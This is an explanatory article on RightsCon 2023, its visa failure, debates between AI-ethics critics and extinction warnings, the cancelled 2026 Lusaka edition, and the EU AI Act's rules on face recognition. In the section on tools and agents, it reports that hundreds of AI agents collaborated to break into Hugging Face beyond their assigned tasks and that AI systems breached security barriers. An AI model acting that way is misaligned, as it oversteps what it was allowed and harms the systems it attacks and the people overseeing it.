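# RightsCon 2023 in San José, Costa Rica, and its debates on AI governance

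## The conference, its participants and those kept out

RightsCon is a conference on human rights and digital technology. Access Now, an international non-profit founded in 2009 to campaign for privacy, free expression and other human rights online, has run it since 2011. The twelfth edition met in San José, Costa Rica, and online from 5 to 8 June 2023. It opened six days after the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI, and closed six days before the European Parliament voted on the EU AI Act. Dozens of its panels were about AI. Several hundred people who had planned to attend, including some speakers, never reached Costa Rica.

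The first meeting, in October 2011, went by the name of the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference and drew about 400 people. For some years the event alternated between Silicon Valley and other parts of the world. After the 2016 presidential election in the United States, as RightsCon explains in a report on how it picks its hosts, the organisers decided not to go back to Silicon Valley and to move to a new region each year. That took them to Canada in 2018 and Tunisia in 2019. San José was to have been next, in 2020, but the pandemic pushed the conference online for three years, and free online tickets more than tripled its size. These are the organisers' own figures, from the outcomes report of RightsCon (2022) and the one that RightsCon issued after San José:

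| Year | Place | Participants | Countries | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Tunis | 2,797 | 122 | 450 |
| 2020 | Online | 7,680 | 158 | 300 |
| 2021 | Online | 9,212 | 164 | 570 |
| 2022 | Online | 9,352 | 162 | 560 |
| 2023 | San José and online | 8,332 | 174 | 638 |

San José was therefore the first in-person edition since Tunis and the first hybrid one. The organisers call it their largest to date. It had the most sessions and the highest in-person attendance, with 2,871 people at the venue, 74 more than in Tunis, but its total attendance was lower than that of the previous two editions. (The in-person and online counts add up to five more than the stated total.) The conference ended on 8 June, according to everything the organisers published nearer the time, though an early notice and some current listings give 9 June.

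### Who took part

Half of the participants came from civil society organisations, such as campaign groups and charities. About 12% came from universities, 9% from companies and 5% from governments. RightsCon said it had received more than 1,880 session proposals, 60% more than the year before. In a survey after the conference, two-thirds of the participants who responded said the programme was too big to navigate.

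Companies were more prominent on stage than their share of participants would suggest. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the sponsors. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke at the opening ceremony, and Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp at Meta, came to defend encryption. The sponsors' critics also attended. Former Twitter employees held a panel to warn that social media platforms were unprepared for the 2024 US election. One former employee, Anika Collier Navaroli, asked for more help for whistleblowers. She had testified to Congress about Twitter's failure to curb violent posts before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Security researchers set up a table to check participants' phones for spyware, and it drew a crowd on all four days.

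Officials also attended, mostly from the United Nations and from governments sympathetic to the cause. *Rights Con Costa Rica 2023* (McClearn, 2023), a student's account of the week, lists Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, among the main-stage speakers. Much of the programme was more modest. *Peeking Behind The Curtain* (Ben Yakir, 2023) describes a workshop by the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies together with rights groups, investors and academics. Participants played telecoms executives, while the hosts played the repressive government of an invented republic and made demands on them. One man who had lived through an internet shutdown in his home country said that a plain notice from the phone company, stating that the government had ordered the shutdown, had cleared up confusion and made it easier for people to organise.

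### AI in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) was a common topic of conversation. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. In an open letter eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis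 of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

In notes for journalists at the event, RightsCon's organisers complained that amid the optimism and foreboding about generative AI, many people "overlook the ways in which AI applications are already impacting lives". They pointed reporters to Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane, two researchers known for work on such harms.

Context's reporter, Avi Asher-Schapiro, wrote that AI dominated the debate, with dozens of panels and speakers on its possible harms and on proposals to regulate it, "a marked increase from previous years". This is one journalist's judgement, though it comes from covering the whole event. In the organisers' report, however, the top three programme categories are online hate and violence, tactics for activists, and digital security. Both accounts can be right, because dozens of panels is still a small part of 638 sessions,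 and the programme sorted sessions into 19 tracks, so a panel on facial recognition could as easily be listed under surveillance as under AI. AI seems to have been the subject people talked about most, but it is less certain that it took up most of the timetable.

### The visa failure

Many of the people due in San José would have needed extensive documents to apply for a Costa Rican visa in the ordinary way. Access Now tried to spare them this by agreeing a procedure with the Costa Rican authorities under which participants would apply through a channel the organisers set up and receive a visa on arrival.

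The procedure broke down in the final days before the opening. The organisers wrote that the government "failed to uphold its previous commitments" in a note to Access Now's *Joint Statement*, which they published during the conference. McClearn dates the refusal to two days before the start. Costa Rica had also ended visa-free entry without warning shortly before the conference for citizens of one country, which the organisers did not name. By their count, more than 300 people from 64 countries could not travel. Almost all came from what many participants called the Global Majority, meaning the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and their diasporas.

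One of those kept out was Obioma Adesewa Okonkwo, a Nigerian lawyer who was due to speak. She told Context that she had applied for a visa months ahead but still didn't have one as the conference approached, so she cancelled her trip and asked to join online. Her visa application eventually failed. Nanjala Nyabola, a member of Access Now's board, said that Costa Rican agents at the border had singled out many Black and brown participants, held them for up to three hours and later deported some.

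Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, rejected the blame in a video statement. He said the government had not kept the 300 people out; they had "failed to comply with the minimum requirements to enter the country". But according to Access Now, the arrangement was meant to let people set out without the usual visa. His statement leaves open whether the government had promised to let them in anyway.

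In the same note, the organisers acknowledged that they had steered people into a process that left them few alternatives when it failed. By then, anyone who had relied on it had no time left to go to a consulate.

Several speakers on panels about Africa could not take part in person, Context reported. On the Tuesday of the conference Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, told her audience that "the biggest apartheid system that exists today is the visa system". More than a hundred organisations signed the joint statement, which asked governments that host such meetings to commit formally to giving every participant a clear way to enter the country.

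It is hard to tell how far the visa failure changed the make-up of the conference as a whole. In the San José report the organisers present Africa as the fastest-growing region, up from 7% of registrations in 2020 to 12% in 2023, but their 2022 report puts Africa at 15%. African registrations therefore fell from roughly 1,400 at the online conference of 2022 to 1,036 in 2023, although the conference went to Central America partly to be easier to reach. The visas cannot explain all of the fall, since Okonkwo and others like her could still join online, and online attendance fell generally once people could attend in person. The share from Latin America and the Caribbean, the host region, rose from 14% to 22%.

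After the event, RightsCon's team and Access Now published an open letter of apology. They wrote that they "weren't adequately prepared" and that during the week they had relied on the people who had suffered at the border to help them respond. They promised to be more open about how they choose a host country, to rethink support for travel and visas, and to reconsider the size of the event.

### Taipei and Lusaka

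During the conference, Access Now was still writing about a 2024 RightsCon, but none took place. Instead, the team held 19 consultation calls, for which more than 700 people registered. It scheduled the next edition for February 2025, when about 5,600 people from 154 countries took part in Taipei and online.

The organisers chose Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, for RightsCon 2026, clearly with the visa problems in San José in mind. When they announced the choice, they stressed that Zambia let in citizens of 167 countries without a visa and had a standard online procedure for the rest. The visas were in order this time, but the Zambian government stopped the conference altogether.

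Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) gives a day-by-day account. On 26 April the Zambian government endorsed the conference in a press release. On the 27th, eight days before the opening, an official at the technology ministry called to say that Chinese diplomats were putting pressure on Zambia because Taiwanese participants planned to attend in person. On the evening of the 28th state media announced a postponement. The next day the ministry sent a letter over WhatsApp asking for more disclosure about session themes to ensure "full alignment with Zambia's national values". Several sources then told Access Now informally that to save the event it would have to tone down certain topics and exclude some participants, including the Taiwanese, even from the online sessions, and it refused.

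Zambia's technology minister publicly gave a different reason, saying that some speakers still lacked administrative and security clearances, according to Semafor's *Zambia cancels tech and rights summit over Taiwan participation* (2026). Neither government replied to the reporters who asked in the first days about the alleged Chinese pressure. The Zambian government did not answer questions from Hendrix (2026) for *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires ‘Full Alignment’ With 'National Values'*. Satter (2026), reporting for Reuters, received no immediate response from the Chinese embassy in Washington, and Focus Taiwan heard nothing from the embassy in Lusaka or the two Zambian ministries it approached.

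The case for Chinese pressure rests on what Zambian officials told the organisers and on unnamed local sources. Human Rights Watch (2026) heard the same from an activist on the Lusaka organising committee but could not verify it independently. The government also had a domestic motive. President Hakainde Hichilema faced an election in August, and his government had been arresting critics under new laws on online speech, which thousands of visiting activists would surely have discussed. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* makes this argument at length while still treating Beijing as the main cause, and *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (Li, 2026) also combines the two explanations. The timing suggests that China played the larger part. The election and the speech laws were already public knowledge on 26 April, when the government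 was still promoting the conference, and domestic politics alone does not explain why it reversed its position within two days.

RightsCon (2026) announced a 24-hour online summit for 22 September in place of the Lusaka conference. The registration page listed a little over 50 sessions, compared with the more than 500 planned for Lusaka.

### What survives of the sessions

In their open letter, the organisers said they had paused for reflection instead of reporting on outcomes as usual. They eventually published a report some time after mid-September 2023, and the attendance figures above come from it. It contains little on AI. The coalitions RightsCon chose to list there deal with digital education, election protection and the surveillance of migrants, and the statements deal with spyware, encryption and online abuse. The item closest to AI is a call by UN experts for more oversight of new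 and emerging technologies.

Only people who registered for San José can open the recordings on the conference platform. RightsCon told journalists at the time that many sessions would also go on Access Now's YouTube channel. The rules forbade anyone to record workshops and roundtables without the consent of the people in the room, and participants who wore a red lanyard had asked not to be photographed or quoted. These precautions were sensible for a meeting attended by many dissidents, and they mean that some of the frankest discussion has no public record.

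For many of the AI sessions, the only remaining record is the notice the hosts posted beforehand, with a title, a summary and a list of speakers. These notices are good evidence of what the hosts wanted to discuss in June 2023, but not of what anyone said. Even the speaker lists may be inaccurate, because more than 300 people learned only in the last days before the conference that they would not be travelling.

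## Responses to the warnings of human extinction

The conference opened with an argument about the race between Google and Microsoft. Kent Walker of Google shared the stage with Gideon Lichfield, the editor of Wired, and Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab. In *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, a newsletter for MIT Technology Review, Ryan-Mosley (2023) wrote that Lichfield and Aneja went "toe to toe" with Walker, but quoted only Lichfield. Lichfield recalled that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said he wanted to make Google dance. Google had danced, Lichfield said, and now everyone was "jumping into the void holding our noses" because two companies were trying to beat each other.

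Walker responded by describing the good that AI could do, for example in drug discovery, and restated Google's commitment to human rights. Context also quotes him as saying "we recognize risks of these technologies" and reports that he said human rights standards should guide them. Neither account mentions a reply to the complaint about the race. According to Ryan-Mosley, speakers in several other sessions returned to the subject. They blamed the rush to release large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the pursuit of profit, and did not accept that the rush was inevitable.

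On Tuesday, Timnit Gebru called the extinction warnings "a diversion tactic" and said that "ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake." She said the people giving these warnings were the same ones who had put billions of dollars into the companies. She was scathing about Geoffrey Hinton, who she said had compared GPT-4 a few months earlier to a caterpillar that takes in data and becomes a butterfly, and was now calling it an existential risk. Her own worries were the environmental harm from running large models and the treatment of low-paid moderators, who had developed post-traumatic stress while making ChatGPT's output less toxic. Gebru says that Google fired her for raising concerns of this kind in internal research.

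Frederike Kaltheuner, who directed technology work at Human Rights Watch, wanted the debate to start from known risks. She feared "absolutely reckless use cases", such as chatbots in mental health therapy. On the future of humanity, she asked, "Whose extinction?" She said historically marginalised people were already suffering harm, so she found the warnings "a bit cynical". Courtney Radsch, of a technology policy institute at UCLA Law School that hosted two roundtables on AI regulation, was more concerned about the power of companies. AI "is reinforcing the power of big tech", she said, because a technology that depends on data leads to the collection of data about everything.

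Meredith Whittaker argued that doomsday predictions about AI overshadowed harms that researchers had documented for years, "piling up the receipts". Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind an encrypted messaging app. She had come to San José to talk about encryption, but she spoke mostly about AI in an interview with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which the Malay Mail carried on the opening day. She had left Google in 2019 after clashing with it over a US military contract and other issues. She saw the AI boom as an outgrowth of the business of collecting people's data, which only a few companies could afford to do at the necessary scale.

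Gebru and 15 other women and non-binary experts, including Marianne Díaz Hernández, a campaigner at Access Now, had already made part of this case on 8 May, three weeks before the extinction statement. Their letter, Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), replied to Hinton, who had just left Google and begun to warn about digital intelligence. When a CNN interviewer asked him about whistleblowers such as Gebru, he had answered that their concerns were not as "existential" as his own. The signatories rejected the idea that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". The accompanying press release, Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), noted that the White House had held a summit on AI with the chief executives of Google and Microsoft the week before.

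### Tools, agents and their makers

In her remark about tools, Gebru made one claim about what AI is and another about how calling it an agent affects public debate. The first was a fair description of ChatGPT in June 2023, which produced text when someone typed a request. It was a weaker answer to the extinction warnings, which were mostly about systems that did not exist yet.

The argument that AI is just a tool is weaker still now. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR, found that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while recognising that this lay outside their assigned tasks. People can still disagree about whether such systems have intentions in any deep sense. But "tool" is a poor word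 for software that does this, and anyone who relied on the word to dismiss loss of control would not have anticipated the break-in.

The claim about responsibility holds up better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, warns that organisations may overstate how independent their systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them. That danger remains even when the systems really do act by themselves. The law has long held employers responsible for much of what their employees do, even though employees are not tools. In a 2026 statement, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen accepted that AI systems had breached security barriers and attacked other companies, but still blamed their makers for deploying them without adequate safeguards.

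### Money and motive

Several critics thought it suspicious that the people warning of extinction were also building the technology. In Amnesty International's *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman called it a "brutal double irony" that the signatories of the extinction statement had created the technology they were warning about and that their companies had the power to make it safe.

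This is true of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, but not of everyone who signed. More than a hundred signatories were professors of AI, as *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) noted two months later. Yoshua Bengio was not selling a chatbot. Hinton had left Google, but the May letter also complained of former executives who became activists after profiting from the systems they had created.

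When someone does have a financial interest, that is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't prove them wrong. It also isn't obvious whether a company benefits from warning that its product might kill everyone, because the warning advertises the product's power but also invites regulation. The argument about motive is much more convincing when it concerns who should write the rules. Whittaker feared that the industry would have too much influence over its own regulation, which is a sensible fear whether or not the danger is real, and perhaps more sensible if it is.

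### Documented and speculative harms

The most widely shared argument at RightsCon was about priorities. Ryan-Mosley's newsletter lists some of the harms that were already well documented:

- social media algorithms that favour extreme content whether or not it is accurate
- scoring systems that discriminate when they assess people's risk of committing welfare fraud
- facial recognition that is less accurate on darker-skinned women than on white men
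- training data that companies scrape from the web without clear consent.

These harms have known victims, and campaigners can point to particular systems that somebody could fix or switch off. Editors at the journal *Nature* agreed that summer, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. A one per cent chance of killing everyone now alive equals about 80 million expected deaths. Few documented harms come near that, so the warning deserves attention even from people who think it is probably mistaken.

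The Berlin-based non-profit AlgorithmWatch distrusts this kind of calculation. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) note that such probabilities come from polling experts about something unprecedented. They are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which can be tested by repeated trials. The three argue that if you multiply even a small guess by all the people who might ever live, no present concern can compete. They also describe a slower route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any grave threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI. They suspect a bias against such slow risks, but grant that this suspicion needs empirical research.

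Their complaint about future generations is a good one against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, but the calculation above counts only people alive today. The complaint about guesswork is more serious, because nobody can show that the right figure is one per cent rather than a hundredth of that, though they can't show that it is zero either.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) raises a different objection. Theorists had predicted an intelligence explosion for sixty years, but by 2025 none of its prerequisites had appeared, such as AI that improves itself or strategically works against its makers. The paper concludes that people should lower their estimates of near-term catastrophe. That is reasonable, but new evidence can also raise those estimates. The paper's evidence ends in 2025, and the break-in at Hugging Face came the following July.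 Anyone who lowered their estimate because nothing of the kind had happened should have raised it at least a little since.

### "Whose extinction?"

Kaltheuner's question is more about the use of the word "existential" than about the probability of extinction, which it doesn't dispute. The May letter had already called the risk existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management, and for people who lose vital financial services because of encoded bias.

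Human extinction would kill marginalised people as well, so they have as much reason as anyone to want to prevent it. The letter also stretches the word's meaning. Losing asylum can lead to a person's death, but a policy that protects asylum may do nothing about the dangers Hinton had in mind, and a policy that addresses those dangers may do nothing to protect asylum.

The signatories wanted the media and policymakers to consult the communities that technology harms most, and to stop letting a small group of men in the industry rank the dangers. This demand would be fair even if every extinction warning were correct. It had particular force in San José, where several speakers on panels about Africa were missing.

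### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru called the warnings a diversion, and Whittaker said they overshadowed existing harms. Both are claims about cause and effect that researchers can test, at least in part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

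One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms.

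| Study | Date | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | Capability +0.18 on a five-point scale |
| 2 | May 2024 | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 on ten-point scales |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | Capability +0.12 on a five-point scale; likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 on ten-point scales |

After statistical adjustment, only the increase in the first study was clearly significant. The only result that suggests distraction, a drop in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In the first and third studies, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, as expected. But people in every group of the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential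 ones. Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The survey is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about discrimination or lost jobs. But the speakers in San José were mostly worried about governments, journalists and funders, and a survey of the public provides little evidence about them. Ministers have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so they have to choose between risks, while survey participants can rate every risk highly. The review of anthropomorphism makes much the same point about the study.

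The evidence on institutions is thinner. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They also report that the foundation placed an adviser, through a fellowship, with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that people worried about extinction have money and access, but the distraction argument also requires that the money and time would otherwise have gone to present harms, which the paper doesn't establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument "largely unsupported", while allowing that some distraction is possible. One of its examples is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who dealt with present-day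 problems of AI while remaining critical of proposals about future risks.

The two kinds of danger may also share a cause, the race between companies that Lichfield described in the opening session. Racing leaves companies less time to test a product for bias and to find out whether they can control it.

### Remedies offered in 2023

Whittaker put her hopes in privacy law and labour organising. She expected a law limiting how much data companies could collect to curb AI developers' power by depriving them of raw material. The effect would be partial, because chatbots learn much of what they know from public text, such as Wikipedia articles and patents. She also pointed to the American screenwriters' and actors' unions, which wanted limits on generative AI in their workplaces. She said regulation would be meaningful only if it came from "the people who are most at risk of harm".

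Campbell and Kleinman proposed three steps for generative AI in their Amnesty article. First, companies should carry out human rights due diligence as described in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which means continually working to find a product's actual and potential harms, be open about them, prevent or reduce them, and make amends to people who suffer them. Second, companies should involve academics, civil society and marginalised communities while they are still designing products. Campbell and Kleinman supported this step with the example of early versions of ChatGPT, which had suggested that Indigenous women were "worth" less than other people. Third, in the absence of regulation, human rights organisations should learn how the tools work and take the lead in identifying harm.

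Due diligence covers potential harms, so companies can do it without deciding whether extinction is likely. A company that took it seriously would have to examine the risk of losing control of a system as well as the risk of bias. Enforcement is weak, because the Guiding Principles don't legally bind companies and Amnesty's plan relied on the same firms whose race Lichfield had complained about.

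### Civil society and the warnings of 2026

In AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 paper, Loi and colleagues are less dismissive than Gebru was. They write that they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject an exclusive focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match human abilities in every area) when highly capable models already need urgent governance. They would rather assess each system's effect on fundamental rights and investigate particular cases, such as the conditions of the workers who train AI.

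A new round of extinction warnings came a year later. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. The old argument about motive is harder to use against someone who has just resigned, although former employees may still own shares.

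Writers on the left disagreed about how to respond. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), whose headline would have suited a panel in San José, argues that AI's damage is already visible. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) drew the opposite lesson from the recent incidents and told readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Franzen was less worried about extinction than about people who use AI to oppress and kill others.

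On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair competition. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), they allege that the companies knowingly created technology that could be catastrophic for humanity. Much of their case draws on statements by the companies' own leaders. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write of the companies' warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", along with similar remarks by Altman and Elon Musk.

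No court has yet tested these allegations. Gebru heard the warnings as a way for companies to escape responsibility, but the plaintiffs treat them as admissions. The complaint also makes it hard to believe that executives invented the danger to distract people from ChatGPT's faults. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The warnings are also more damaging to the companies than Loi and colleagues suggested when they wrote that such risks don't threaten business models or investors' returns. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

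In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs are asking the judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. This is more than Whittaker or Amnesty asked for in 2023.

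## The EU AI Act and the people it left out

While speakers in San José disagreed about which dangers of AI deserved attention first, the European Union had to decide the same question as it wrote the EU AI Act. The Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do.

The European Commission's public guide, *AI Act*, describes the law's four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on data quality, testing, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring borrowers, policing or border control. Makers of chatbots and image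 generators have lighter duties, chiefly telling people that they are dealing with AI. The Act does not regulate most other software.

How well the law protects someone depends on which list an AI system is on and who is exempt. Campaigners fought mostly over those lists and exemptions.

### Where the Act stood during RightsCon

The AI Act needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The Council had agreed its position in late 2022. Two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. They voted separately on a ban on face recognition in public places, which passed by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions. According to *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*, a report in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe, the negotiators had thought the vote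 on the ban might be close. The full Parliament was due to vote on 14 June.

Talks in the Parliament on the text of the AI Act had finished in May, so Context was not quite right to report that talks there "broke down" in the middle of RightsCon over police use of face recognition. *EU Parliament Votes to Limit Use of AI* (Deutsch, 2023) reported that a political deal had fallen apart late that week, and The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* identifies the deal as an agreement not to propose new amendments.

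The deadline for amendments was 7 June, the third day of RightsCon, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. That week the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, proposed letting police use live face recognition in exceptional cases. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* says the proposal surprised the other groups because the EPP had already won a concession allowing police to search recorded footage with a court's permission.

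The European Parliament's transcript of the 13 June debate, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), supports this version. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, told the EPP to respect the compromise instead of undermining it. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, said the EPP's amendments would make the bans meaningless. The next day the Parliament rejected the amendments and adopted the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

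Parliament adopted the committees' text word for word, according to *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The closest of the separate votes on biometric surveillance had a margin of 38 in a chamber of 705. So the ban was in some danger while RightsCon was meeting, but the Act as a whole was not. The trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission, began almost immediately after the vote.

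### Two sessions on the limits of EU law

On the day the amendments closed, Amnesty planned to host a session in San José called "Digital rights (not) for all". Amnesty International (2023) listed five speakers: its own Imogen Richmond-Bishop and Mher Hakobyan, Sarah Chander of EDRi, Alejandro Moledo of the European Disability Forum and Caterina Rodelli of Access Now. They were to give examples from policing, disability rights and migration of people left worse off by gaps in EU digital law. They also planned to discuss how the lawmaking process creates these gaps by excluding people.

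The announcement doesn't include the examples, but the organisations were campaigning on the AI Act, and their reactions to the Parliament's vote a week later give a fair idea of their concerns. They had won a great deal on policing. In a statement for Amnesty International (2023), Hakobyan welcomed the ban on mass surveillance and asked negotiators to keep it, because "there is no human rights compliant way to use remote biometric identification".

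They did worse on the other two subjects, disability and migration. EDRi reported that the Parliament had rejected amendments to make AI systems accessible to disabled people and to prevent "digital pushbacks", the use of technology to keep migrants from reaching or crossing a border. Access Now also criticized the outcome for migrants in the headline of *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), which described dangerous AI surveillance as banned, "but not for migrant people at the borders".

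The following day 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, planned a session on how EU legislation affects the Global South. Its speakers were Nadim Nashif and Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of 7amleh, Alia Al Ghussain of Amnesty, Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and Tomiwa Ilori of the University of Pretoria. The session centred on privacy and social media moderation, so it probably concerned the EU's data protection and platform laws more than the AI Act. The hosts noted that the EU wanted its laws to inspire other countries. They expected this to strengthen free expression in many cases and to deepen existing inequalities in others.

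Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, expressed the same ambition in Strasbourg, where she told the Parliament that the Act was a chance to underline the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become standards elsewhere. But a country that copies the Act gets only the protections its own government enforces. Hakobyan had asked the EU to ban the export of mass surveillance technology. The final law covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use there, so a European company may still sell a system abroad that it could not legally sell in the EU.

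### What 150 organisations wanted

On 12 July 2023, as the negotiations began, 150 organisations published a joint list of demands. The four organisations on Amnesty's panel were among its 13 drafters. Access Now's *Civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* is the fullest account of what these groups wanted, and in several places goes beyond what the Parliament had just adopted.

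Much of it concerned the people affected by AI. Before using a high-risk system, every company or public body would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, involve the people affected and publish the result. It would also have to enter the system in a public register. People would have a right to know when AI had been used in deciding their case, to complain to a regulator and to obtain a remedy. Campaign groups could bring their own complaints. All AI systems would have to be accessible to disabled people.

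The signatories also wanted complete bans on several practices:

- face recognition in public places, live or on recorded footage, by anyone
- predictions of crime, whether about individuals or neighbourhoods
- risk profiles of individual migrants, and forecasts that authorities use to stop migration
- software that claims to read people's emotions.

They opposed the Council's plan to exempt national security altogether.

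Civil society groups' remaining complaint was about Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. The Council and the Parliament had each added a way for a company to decide that its own product was not high-risk. In Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023), Daniel Leufer of Access Now said companies would be "hugely incentivised" to opt out, and he thought the Parliament's version of the loophole was worse than the Council's.

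### Live face recognition in three drafts

The Act's term for live face recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification". As people walk past a camera, software compares their faces with a watch list, usually without their knowledge.

In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, except to find missing people, prevent attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. Serious crimes were those in the 32 categories of the European arrest warrant that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. EDRi complained that these exceptions would have allowed police to use cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants. The Council wanted even wider exceptions. The Parliament's text of June 2023 removed the exceptions and extended the ban from the police to everyone.

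The final law is much closer to the Commission's draft. *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes exceptions for threats to life, terrorist attacks and suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. It also keeps the exception for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking.

The Act has more safeguards than the 2021 draft. The list of crimes has 16 entries. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, and they must first assess the effect on rights. A court or independent authority has to approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use the system, so a government can choose a complete ban.

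The best-known argument for the exceptions came from Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP. He told the Parliament that 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours of disappearing, and that police should be able to use every tool in that time. Governments made a broader case. Several had said they would not accept a ban, and the reasoning they finally agreed on is in the preamble to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It allows live recognition for "a substantial public interest, the importance of which outweighs the risks". Governments also pointed to the EU treaty, which leaves national security to each country. But Austria and Germany openly objected to the wide police powers in the Council's position.

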